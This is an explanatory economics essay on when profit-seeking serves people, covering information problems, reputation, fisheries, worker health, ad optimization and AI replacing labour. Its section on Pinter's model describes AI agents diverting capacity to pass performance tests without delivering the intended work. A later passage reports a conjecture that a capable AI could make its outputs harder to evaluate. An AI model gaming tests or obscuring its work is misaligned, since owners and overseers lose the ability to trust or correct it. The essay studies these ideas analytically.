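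Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which sellers cheat customers and the honest business that dishonesty drives out. His conclusion comes from a model of what can happen, not from a measurement. Used cars do sell, partly because sellers offer guarantees and buyers hire mechanics.

### One seller and different buyers

Even if buyers can see quality perfectly, a firm with market power may not provide what they want. Suppose a monopolist sells one model of heater at a single price. A plain heater costs nothing to make, and a safety switch would add 3 to the cost of each heater. Ann would pay 15 for a plain heater and 9 more for the switch. Ben would pay 12 for a plain heater and 1 more for the switch.

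Without the switch, the firm's highest profit is 24, which it gets by charging 12 and selling to both buyers. With the switch, its highest profit is 21, which it gets by charging 24 and selling only to Ann. The firm therefore leaves the switch out, although two switches would be worth 10 to the buyers and cost 6.

The firm sets its price to keep Ben, so Ann's concern for safety does not affect its profit. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes the failure to prices that do not reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would have bought anyway. If the customers closest to leaving care more about quality than the others do, a monopolist may provide too much quality. In a competitive market, another firm would sell Ann a heater with a switch.

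### Cost-cutting that no contract forbids

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a private firm to run a service such as a prison. The government can describe the basic service in a contract but can't foresee every way of changing it. The contractor might, for example, hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract. Both sides can see that quality has suffered, but neither can prove it to a court.

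In their model, the contractor keeps all the savings from a cost cut and ignores the damage to quality. A public manager needs the government's permission to make the cut and bargains for a share of the net benefit, so the manager takes the damage into account but has a weaker incentive to save.

For example, suppose that e units of effort save 20√e, and that a public manager is irreplaceable and gets half of the net benefit. The contractor puts in 100 units and saves 200, regardless of how much quality suffers. The table shows the total gain to everyone after subtracting effort and lost quality.

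| Quality lost per 1 saved | Best possible gain | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 80 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −60 | 3 |

The provider can also work on improving quality, and the contractor has at least as strong an incentive to do so as the public manager. Hart and colleagues therefore find that a contractor always has lower costs but may deliver higher or lower quality. In their model, cutting costs does not take effort away from improving quality, whereas it would if the two tasks were substitutes for the agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The cuts themselves reduce quality, so giving the contractor more time would not help.

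Competition can solve the problem completely if customers buy the service themselves, can judge its quality, and can choose among perfectly competitive suppliers at every level of quality. A cost cut that damages quality then lowers the price the contractor can charge by the value of the damage, so the contractor chooses the best possible level in every row of the table. Hart and colleagues consider it a good assumption that customers can judge quality for most goods, plausible for education, and probably wrong for health care. Prisons don't meet the conditions because prisoners can't choose another supplier.

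### Harm to outsiders and missing markets

Suppose that 2√h of the 5√h benefit in the factory example goes to workers' families and public hospitals. The workers will then give up only 3√h in pay, and the manager chooses h = 42 instead of 56. *Incomplete Markets* treats externalities like this one as missing markets. Here, the families have no way to pay the factory for keeping their relatives well. Markets for the distant future are often missing too, because people and firms cannot or will not make more than limited commitments. A worker who cares a great deal about being healthy at seventy may find no employer who can credibly offer that.

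Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, argue that such failures are everywhere, rather than exceptions that a government can fix one by one. In the ideal economy, the side effects of a small price change cancel out. If bread becomes more expensive, bakers gain what their customers lose, and small changes in what people buy or make hardly matter because everyone had already chosen the best plan. But if information is imperfect or markets are missing, a price change can also affect average quality or the number of accidents, for example, and no individual takes these effects into account.

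Greenwald and Stiglitz give the example of drivers who are partly insured and so take too little care. A small tax on alcohol would reduce accidents at almost no cost to drinkers. A larger tax would cost drinkers more, and the government should stop raising it when the cost of a further increase equals the benefit of the accidents it prevents. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that taxes or subsidies of this kind, combined with suitable payments to those who lose, almost always exist and can make everyone better off. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reassesses the welfare theorems in light of this result.

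The result shows that some improvement is possible, but not that it is large. Greenwald and Stiglitz also leave out politics and acknowledge that critics may doubt whether a real government could achieve the improvement.

### What people own

When local non-satiation fails, the result is mostly waste. If Ben has everything he wants and money to spare, others could use the money without making him worse off, but market trade won't transfer it to them.

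A more serious limitation is that Pareto efficiency can let people starve, even if all the premises hold. Suppose Ann owns all the food and cares only about herself, while Ben owns only his labor, which nobody wants to buy. If Ann eats everything and Ben starves, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because feeding Ben would make Ann worse off.

The theorem protects people only through what they own or can sell. If the factory's workers were poorer and would give up only 1√h in pay for better health, the manager would spend 30 on their health, and this would be just as efficient as spending 56. Future generations and animals have no money, so firms serve them only if someone with money cares about them. People who live on their wages would lose most of their protection if AI made their labor worthless.

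The theorem also takes people's preferences as given. If a firm lies about its product, the premise of full information fails. But if it gets customers to crave something that harms them, all the premises may still hold, and the outcome is then efficient as judged by the new cravings. The theorem therefore doesn't cover part of Christiano's worry about manipulated consumers.

### Reputation, liability and regulation

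Defenders of profit-seeking can reply that societies have ways to restore the conditions under which profit serves consumers. Firms that want repeat customers protect their reputations, courts make firms pay for the harm they cause, and regulators tax pollution or set safety standards. Under good laws, an owner who maximizes profit would then serve people well, even without caring about them.

This reply is strong for attributes that someone can check. Suppose a precaution costs 40 and prevents harm worth 100. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm will take the precaution. But if victims can prove who harmed them in only 30 percent of cases, the firm expects to pay 30 and won't take it. Liability therefore works badly for the kind of damage Hart and colleagues describe, which a court can't verify.

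Regulators face a similar problem. To correct a monopolist's choice of quality, they need to know how much the average customer values it, and Spence points out that this is hard to find out because prices don't reveal it. Hart and colleagues note that any regulation can be seen as another incomplete contract, and that lazy or corrupt politicians may write bad contracts.

Private remedies for uncertain quality can also undermine the assumption that firms take prices as given. Akerlof warns that the institutions providing these remedies are not small competitors, so power can become concentrated. For example, a certifier that every seller needs can charge a lot for its approval.

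### An AI agent that values profit and a proxy

So far, whoever runs the firm has wanted only profit. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether markets can restrain an AI agent that also wants something else. (Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives the author's own views.)

In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses some of it, a, for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software that the owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The owner then hires workers, L, and the firm's output is

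z·L^ℓ·a^γ

where z is productivity, and ℓ and γ show how strongly output depends on labor and useful AI. The two are complements in production. The agent maximizes

m × profit + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

where ψ is the weight on the proxy score, b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops paying, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible disaster.

If all the agents start to divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI more profitable at the margin, which gives agents more reason to stop diverting. Pinter calls this *price discipline*. An agent that puts only a small weight on the proxy may divert nothing.

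We can see how strong this restraint is with the exponents from one of Pinter's examples, ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. If agents divert half of the capacity, output and wages each fall by 13 percent, and the marginal profit from useful AI rises by 74 percent. Even at a constant wage, it would have risen by 59 percent because useful AI had become scarcer. So falling wages contribute a fairly small part of the restraint, and that part comes at workers' expense.

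The restraint also depends on the assumptions that the agent values profit and that firms cannot produce anything without useful AI. The second assumption ensures that no agent diverts everything, much as the need for healthy workers kept the amended factory's manager from letting health fall to its lower bound.

In this model, putting more weight on profit is good for people because the only way to earn profit is to produce things they want. An agent that cared only about profit would divert nothing from its firm, but in Akerlof's market it would sell low-quality goods to buyers who can't tell the difference. Price discipline keeps an agent working for its firm, but whether that work benefits anyone else depends on the other premises of the welfare theorem.

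### When everyone expects a disaster

Diversion can also harm other firms. In Pinter's model, it raises the probability of a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output. This reduces the profit the agent can expect from useful work, but not the proxy score. So if agents expect others to divert a lot, each has more reason to divert too. This effect would disappear if the profit and the proxy score fell in the same proportion.

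The economy can then settle at more than one level of diversion. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which a common loss would destroy 99 percent of output. The table adds the consequences of each equilibrium, calculated from the model's equations, with output equal to 1 when nobody diverts.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Probability of a common loss | Output people can expect to keep |
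|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 0.01 |

Only expectations differ between the rows; the technology and the agents' objectives are the same. The middle equilibrium, at 35 percent diversion, is unstable. If agents expect slightly less diversion than that and keep revising their expectations to match what happens, diversion falls to 3 percent. If they expect slightly more, it rises to 87 percent. Price discipline operates in every row, but in the worst case agents expect people to keep so little profit that it can't outweigh the proxy score.

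Firms may also install too much AI, because each ignores its small effect on wages and the common risk. This is the kind of inefficiency that Greenwald and Stiglitz describe. In one single-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

All this assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the AI in many firms. The controller knows that diversion will lower its firms' wage bill, which encourages diversion, but will also put all their profits at risk, which discourages it. Either effect can be larger.

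### Goods that replace each other

With two sectors, prices can restrain agents in another way. Suppose people want a final product that combines software with devices, and device makers install more AI capacity. The device makers produce more, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work on software then pays better, so agents in that sector divert less. In one of Pinter's examples, diversion falls more in the software sector than it rises among device makers.

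This cross-sector restraint depends on how easily one good replaces the other. When the device sector grows, the price of software rises less if customers can easily substitute devices for software. The growth also raises wages for everyone, which makes useful work on software less profitable. Pinter shows that, holding common risk fixed, the wage effect outweighs the price effect once the elasticity of substitution exceeds 1 + 1/ℓ. Adding capacity to the device sector then increases diversion in the software sector instead of reducing it.

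With ℓ = 0.4, the threshold is 3.5, so even moderate substitutes can provide some restraint. Above the threshold, wages can still restrain diversion, but expanding one sector no longer improves how agents in the other behave.

In another version of the model, Pinter lets AI take over more production tasks, reducing the share that needs people from 65 to 55 percent. With AI capacity fixed, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent because the agent's useful work is worth more. The agents serve their owners better and output rises by 5 percent, but wages fall by 11 percent.

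### Numbers from language models

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, or how much they value a proxy compared with profit. Pinter therefore asked four language models, three times each, for plausible estimates of how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 percent of capacity, and how much income would survive that loss.

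Each of the central answers gives a single equilibrium. Across these equilibria, 1 to 7 percent of capacity is diverted and the probability of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These figures are weak evidence that markets will restrain AI agents. Pinter acknowledges that the low level of diversion is largely an input to the economic model, supplied by language models. The language models had no data on diversion, so their estimates were in effect guesses about how systems like themselves would behave. The estimates also varied a lot. Two of the 36 proposed scenarios imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent, and Pinter could again get three equilibria by combining numbers from the ranges in a single answer.

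## Optimizers that look further ahead

A good reputation restrains a profit-seeking firm only if the firm cares enough about later profit. A firm that is closing next week has little reason to protect its reputation. Defenders of profit-seeking often extend the argument to everything a firm depends on, saying that a patient optimizer will look after its workers' health, its customers' trust and the natural resources it uses because it will need them later.

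Each of these is a *stock*, something that lasts from one period to the next and that an agent can build up or run down. Looking after a stock requires a sacrifice now and brings a benefit later, so it is an investment. Whether the agent makes it depends partly on the agent's *discount factor*, δ, which is the value it places today on receiving 1 in the next period. A more patient agent has a higher δ. If the agent discounts at an interest rate of i, then δ = 1/(1 + i), so a rate of 5 percent gives a δ of about 0.95.

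### Customer trust

Suppose a firm earns 10 a period by selling good products. It could instead sell bad products at the same price, which would earn it 25 once and then nothing, because customers would never come back. With a discount factor of δ per period, the profits from good products are worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + ... = 10/(1 − δ). This is at least 25 if δ is at least 0.6, which means an interest rate of at most 67 percent per period.

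In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) derive a general version of this condition. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy and no court enforces promises, but buyers tell each other at once about any firm that cheats. A firm keeps its promises if the one-time profit from cheating, divided by the honest profit per period, is less than (1 + i)/i. Here the ratio is 2.5, which gives the same limit of 67 percent.

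Whether a firm meets this condition depends on the time between purchases, which is the length of a period in the model. Most firms would easily meet it if customers bought every week or every year. But if customers replace their heaters every ten years, 67 percent per period is only about 5.2 percent a year. A firm that discounts at 7 percent a year would then cheat, although it would be honest if it sold something customers buy often, such as lunches.

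Whether honesty pays also depends on how likely customers are to discover dishonesty. Suppose a dishonest firm earns 25 each period until someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure each period is one in two, honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.75. If the chance is one in ten, δ must be at least about 0.94. If nobody ever finds out, honesty doesn't pay, however patient the firm is.

The firm must also have something to lose. If the price only covers the cost of a good product, an honest firm makes no profit, so cheating is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay a premium over that cost. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make and a bad one costs 5, and the firm sells the same number either way. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the price must be at least 10.50. The extra 0.50 is the interest on the 5 that the firm could gain by cheating.

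New firms would normally compete this premium away, but customers know a cheaper firm has no reason to be honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, the new firms instead compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign. The premium then pays only a normal return on that spending. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) similarly finds that the premium both deters firms from cutting quality and repays what they invested in their reputations. His *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) shows that reputation generally works imperfectly because it rewards quality after a delay.

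The mechanism fails if the end date is known. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so no premium can keep it honest. Customers who know this will pay only for low quality in that period. The period before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Klein and Leffler note that honesty can survive if nobody knows the end date, but the chance of ending still acts like extra impatience. A manager with a δ of 0.95 and a 40 percent chance of leaving each period will cheat, because the effective δ is only 0.57.

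### A fishery with one owner

Fish left in the sea breed, so a fishery's owner can treat them like money in a bank. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the standard model, in which a stock of x fish grows each year by

r·x·(1 − x/G)

where G is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. If G is 100 and r is 10 percent, growth is fastest at x = 50, where the owner can catch 2.5 fish a year forever.

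Suppose fish always sell for the same price and cost nothing to catch. Leaving one more fish in the sea raises the yearly catch by r(1 − 2x/G). The owner maximizes profit by running down the stock until this return equals the interest rate. The best stock is then 40 at 2 percent interest, 25 at 5 percent and 0 at 10 percent. At 10 percent, catching all 100 fish at once brings in 100, while keeping 50 of them brings in 50 now and 2.5 a year afterwards, worth 75 in total.

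The mathematician Colin Clark published this kind of result in 1973. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition, since a boat that leaves a fish in the sea loses it to another boat. According to Munro and Sumaila, Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded in 1962 that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. Clark argued that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" to maximize profit. This can happen when even the last fish is profitable to catch and the interest rate is high compared with the stock's growth rate. Under Clark's more rigorous condition, an interest rate above twice the growth rate is high enough.

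A more patient owner leaves more fish in the sea, but only up to a point. As the interest rate falls toward zero, the best stock rises toward 50, half of what the sea would hold without fishing. A very patient owner is maximizing the catch, and cares about the number of fish only because it affects the catch. Munro and Sumaila expect private owners to give very little weight to the value people place on a species' existence, and note that a public manager who counts this value may conserve far more.

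### When scarce fish cost more to catch

In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) studied four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) explains that boats use less fuel and labor per fish when fish are plentiful. Once the stocks in the study reached their targets, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch. As fish become scarce, fishing becomes unprofitable long before the stock is gone.

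Suppose each fish in the example sells for 1 and costs 20/x to catch, where x is the stock. Catching one then costs 0.20 when the stock is 100 and 0.80 when it is 25.

| Interest rate | Best stock if catching is free | Best stock if scarce fish cost more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 54 |
| 5% | 25 | 46 |
| 10% | 0 | 37 |
| 20% | 0 | 29 |

Even an owner who cares only about today will stop fishing when the stock falls to 20, because catching another fish would then cost as much as it sells for. The cost of fishing therefore protects the stock from an impatient owner, but less so as fishing gets cheaper. If better sonar cut the cost to a quarter, the best stock at 10 percent interest would fall from 37 to 17, even though the owner would be just as patient.

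Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that fears of extinction under private ownership are "not baseless". Some fish swim in dense schools, so boats can find the last school almost as cheaply as the first. In a comment on the paper, Grafton and his coauthors answered that nobody can presume extinction will be the most profitable choice. They showed that the best stock may stay above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch even when the interest rate is much higher than the growth rate.

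The dispute depends largely on two exponents in the formula for the catch, q·E^α·x^β, where q is a constant, E is fishing effort and x is the fish stock. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the catch responds to effort and to the stock. Clark later proved that if α + β is above 1, extinction is never the most profitable choice, however impatient the owner. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the most profitable choice for some combinations of price, cost and interest rate, so both sides can be right about different species. Munro and Sumaila, who sided with Clark, report that Grafton and colleagues' own estimates of the exponents for one of their fisheries add up to exactly 1.

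The features of a stock can matter more than the agent's patience. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers a species that cannot recover once its numbers fall below some minimum. If the stock is small enough at the start, extinction is the most profitable choice at any interest rate. How the agent discounts also matters. Strulik (2017) finds that extinction is impossible under a time-consistent form of hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls over time, even if the rate starts high.

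### Workers' health

An employer can run down workers' health for a quick gain, much like the fish stock, but can also replace workers who leave. Suppose an easier schedule costs a firm 4 per worker at the start of each year and cuts the chance that the worker burns out and leaves by the end of the year from 40 to 10 percent. If recruiting and training a replacement costs 20, the schedule saves an expected 6 a year later, so it is worth paying for if δ is at least 0.67. If a replacement cost 10, the expected saving would be only 3, and the firm would reject the schedule however patient it was.

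Firms can also reduce turnover by paying an *efficiency wage*, which is more than other employers pay. A worker with a well-paid job to lose has a reason to work carefully and to stay. The efficiency wage works like the price premium, but the employer pays it to the worker. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's observation that goldsmiths earn more than other equally skilled workers because people trust them with precious metals.

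An efficiency wage protects the firm's investment in a worker, but it doesn't necessarily protect the worker. If higher pay persuades exhausted people to stay, the harsh schedule might raise departures only from 10 to 20 percent. The easier schedule would then save an expected 2 and cost 4, so the firm would drop it unless exhaustion also reduced output enough to make up the difference.

The amount real employers gain from looking after their staff is hard to measure. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports a randomized trial of a wellness program among nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois. After more than two years, the program had increased health screening but had no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy employees said they were. Employees who chose to take part already had lower medical costs and healthier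 habits before the program began, so simply comparing them with those who didn't take part would have made the program look successful.

The trial is good evidence that this kind of program doesn't pay for itself quickly. But the program didn't clearly make anyone healthier, so we can learn little from it about whether improving health pays for itself. To find out, we would need to study a change that did improve health, such as cleaner air or shorter night shifts.

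Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, looks at employee satisfaction instead. He finds that from 1984 to 2009, shares in the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" returned about 3.5 percent a year more than their risk would predict. These companies may have had better managers in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that satisfaction caused the returns. If it did, investors were slow to recognize its value, and a manager who wanted to raise this year's share price had too little reason to keep employees happy, even if doing so made the company more valuable in the long run.

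### How far ahead companies look

Many managers say they would put short-term earnings ahead of long-term value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed more than 400 financial executives. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate behavior that makes them look bad.

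Google's search advertising is probably the best-documented example of a company changing how far ahead it looks. Suppose a page shows two ads and users click on each 5 percent of the time, so the page gets 0.10 clicks per view. Showing four ads gives 0.20 clicks at first, but if users learn to ignore ads and the rate falls to 2 percent, the page gets only 0.08. A week-long test would make the four-ad page look better because it would end before users had learned to ignore the ads.

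*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this kind of learning. Two groups of users saw different ads, typically for about three months, and then both groups saw the same ads. Any difference in clicking during this second stage must have come from what users had learned in the first. Users who had seen relevant ads that led to good pages became more willing to click, and users who had seen poor ads became less willing.

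Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, but they worked in Google's search ads group, so this is a company's account of its own success. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* reports a consistent result from three natural experiments with 10 million people, who avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads on its front page.

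Google's longer horizon protected users' willingness to click, but it didn't protect anything that doesn't affect clicking, such as whether people bought things they later regretted but didn't blame on the ads. Google also couldn't wait three months to evaluate every change, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of ad quality. A company that wants to optimize for the distant future usually needs a proxy for it, which can also leave things out.

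### Recommendation systems trained to bring people back

Developers of recommendation systems have the same difficulty. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that it is hard to train a system on whether users keep coming back because return visits are infrequent, delayed, and only partly due to any one recommendation. The study looks for earlier signs among users who had been nearly inactive, about 4 percent of whom became regularly active. Several shallow signs of interest were associated with this change, but the association reversed after controlling for how much content users had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained good signs.

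*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system trained to encourage people to return to content. In a two-month test on Pinterest in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, the system raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. *RecoMind* (2025) uses similar language for a much shorter horizon. Its "long-term" rewards all come within a single session, and a "long watch" lasts at least 10 seconds.

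Even a system that looks months ahead may be optimizing something other than satisfaction. People return to an app because they find it useful, but also because they can't stop using it or their friends are there. On a job site, someone who finds an excellent job may have no reason to come back. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week experiment on the Japanese job platform Wantedly Visit that compared recommendations meant to keep users with ones meant to produce the most matches. The researchers also tracked whether companies left the platform, in case keeping users harmed the companies. This precaution is sensible but covers only people whose departure the platform would notice.

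### Patience and power over the measure

In all three cases, the agent protects a stock as long as the return is higher than the agent's interest rate. Honesty costs the firm 15 now and brings in 10 in every later period, a return of 67 percent. The easier schedule returns 50 percent, and leaving the last few fish returns 10 percent if catching them costs nothing. A more patient agent accepts lower returns, so it protects more. But it still has no reason to protect a stock that no longer adds to its measure, such as the health of a worker about to retire, or a stock that it can replace for less than it costs to protect.

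Patience also makes other investments worthwhile, including some that harm people. Suppose the firm in the trust example can pay 60 to control the only site where customers read reviews. Customers would then never find out about bad products, and the firm could earn 25 in every period instead of 10. The table shows what each plan is worth to the firm.

| δ | Cheat once | Stay honest | Buy the review site and keep cheating |
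|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 33 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 100 | 190 |

The firm is honest only if δ is between 0.6 and 0.75. If δ is lower, the firm cares too little about the future and cheats, and if δ is higher, it cares enough to pay to control what customers know. The same calculation applies to a company that can influence its regulator, and Christiano fears that outcome among others. Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable AI system may start to spend resources on making its outputs harder to evaluate. This is also more worrying if the system is patient, because it would count the benefit over many later evaluations.

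Making control short-lived is more effective than making it more expensive. If the review site cost 200, the firm would still buy it once δ reached 0.925, and at any fixed price, a patient enough firm would buy it. But if there were an even chance of exposure in each period, the firm would expect to gain at most 30 in total from the arrangement, even if customers forgave it afterwards. It would then refuse to pay 60, however patient it was.

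## What happens when AI can replace human labour

In the burnout example, a firm refused to pay for an easier schedule once a replacement worker cost 10 instead of 20. AI could make people much cheaper to replace in most jobs at once. How they fare then depends on their wages and on what protects people who can no longer earn a living from their work.

### A smaller share of a larger income

The constant-elasticity formula can describe an economy that produces output, Y, from human labor, H, and machine labor, M:

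Y = [0.5·M^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If employers pay each kind of labor what its last unit adds to output, people's share of income is H^ρ/(H^ρ + M^ρ). With one unit of each kind of labor, the share is 50 percent and the wage is 0.5, whatever σ is. The table shows what happens when machine labor grows to 100 units.

| σ | People's share of income | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
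| 0.5 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 9% | 30.25 | 2.75 |
| Infinite | 1% | 50.5 | 0.5 |

People's wages can rise even as their share of income falls. At σ = 2, their share drops from 50 to 9 percent, yet they earn 5.5 times as much as before. Adding machines never lowers the wage in this formula. At any finite σ, human and machine labor are complements in production, so more machines raise the wage, and if the two are perfect substitutes, the wage stays the same.

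The share still matters because firms make what people with money will buy. At σ = 2, the owners of the machines have ten times as much to spend as the workers.

### When people run out of tasks of their own

The formula keeps the technology fixed, but AI is also learning to do things that only people could do before. Wages can then fall, as they did in Pinter's model when AI took over more production tasks.

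Suppose production requires many equally important tasks, with σ = 0.5 between them, and there are 10 units of machine labor for each person. Machines can do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. Until b reaches 10/11, output per person is 1/(b²/10 + (1 − b)²), and the wage is (1 − b)² times the square of output.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|
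| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because machines do their own tasks so well that the human tasks limit total output. Wages fall later as people crowd into the few tasks that remain. Once machines can do about 91 percent of the tasks, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and their labour is worth no more than a machine's. So a low σ between tasks protects wages only while enough tasks are left that only people can do.

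*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) plots a similar path, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). Wages grow for a while, then collapse before machines can do everything. The collapse depends on the assumption that the share of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time. If that share stopped at 30 percent in the table, the wage would stay at 4.7, and adding more machines would raise it further.

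*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the long run, when AI can do all economically valuable work and the supply of computation keeps growing. It separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay the same size without holding growth back. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people did this work, its value would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, so at some point using computation would be cheaper.

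Once AI can replace human labour, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computation needed to do the same work. This ceiling stays fixed while output grows with the supply of computation, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Labor's share of income could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together can perform about 10^21. If doing a person's job takes as much computation as a brain performs, the supply of computation would have to grow at least 8,000-fold to match 8 billion people and bring the ceiling on labor's share down to half. But AI may need much less computation than a brain for many jobs, so the share could fall sooner.

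In the table, the wage ends where it began. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages never fall below their pre-AI level if computation and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If a small, representative group of workers left and went back to the old way of producing things, they would produce as much per person as people did before AI. A competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most, so the group's departure can't raise total output. The rest of the economy must therefore lose at least as much as the group produces, and that loss equals the wages the group was earning.

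The result covers total wages, not each person's. If one worker's pay rises from 50 to 150 and another's falls from 50 to 5, the total still rises. Restrepo expects gradual changes if a shortage of computation delays automation. If the delay comes from waiting for better algorithms, he expects people to suffer sudden losses when AI learns to do their last remaining task.

### When a machine costs less than a person's upkeep

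Suppose a person needs 20 a day for food, shelter and other necessities. No employer will pay a person more than it pays for a machine that does the same job equally well. If the machine costs 100 a day, a worker can earn up to 100 and have 80 left after necessities. If it costs 20, the worker can earn just enough to survive, and if it costs 5, even the highest wage the worker can get is 15 short.

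Firms that use machines may outbid people for the land they need, so people may not be able to ignore the machines and go on working for each other, even though Restrepo's argument seems to allow it. Suppose output is 200·√(land × labor), there is one plot of land per person, and machines are perfect substitutes for people. Firms add machines until the last one earns only what it costs.

| Daily cost of a machine | Machines per person | Wage | Wage minus upkeep | Rent on one plot |
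|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 24 | 20 | 0 | 500 |
| 5 | 399 | 5 | −15 | 2,000 |

In the last row, the economy's income after paying for the machines is ten times what it is in the first, but a worker without land can't afford to live. A worker who owns a plot gets 2,005 a day. Restrepo notes that wages and rents together would rise even where wages alone fell. He thinks the fall in wages would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

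The cost of upkeep can change too. If AI made necessities so cheap that a person could live on 4 a day, a wage of 5 would be enough. If AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, upkeep could rise above 20. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a mixture of the two, in which entertainment is abundant but people can't afford things that take a lot of land or energy to produce.

An employer also has to consider mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models an employer that replaces a worker when AI lowers its costs after allowing for risk. Suppose AI costs 20 a day and has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake, while a worker costs 100 and has a 0.2 percent chance. If a mistake costs 5,000, the expected daily cost is 70 for AI and 110 for the worker, so the employer chooses AI. If a mistake costs 20,000, the expected daily cost is 220 for AI and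 140 for the worker, so the employer keeps the worker.

Banerjee and Singh assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than people's pay does. Their model therefore shows what follows if AI undercuts highly skilled workers, but not whether it will.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They start by claiming that all three mostly give people what they want, though not automatically. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for other people.

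They then claim that people keep these systems serving them in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. A state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate its people and avoid angering them too much, just as the factory that needs healthy workers has a reason to look after their health.

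Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces people. Their case is strong for the protection people get from being needed, since they would lose it almost automatically once AI could replace them. The case is weaker for deliberate influence. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, but a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. They worry that voting would still lose influence because politicians would come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and governments would have less to fear from protest.

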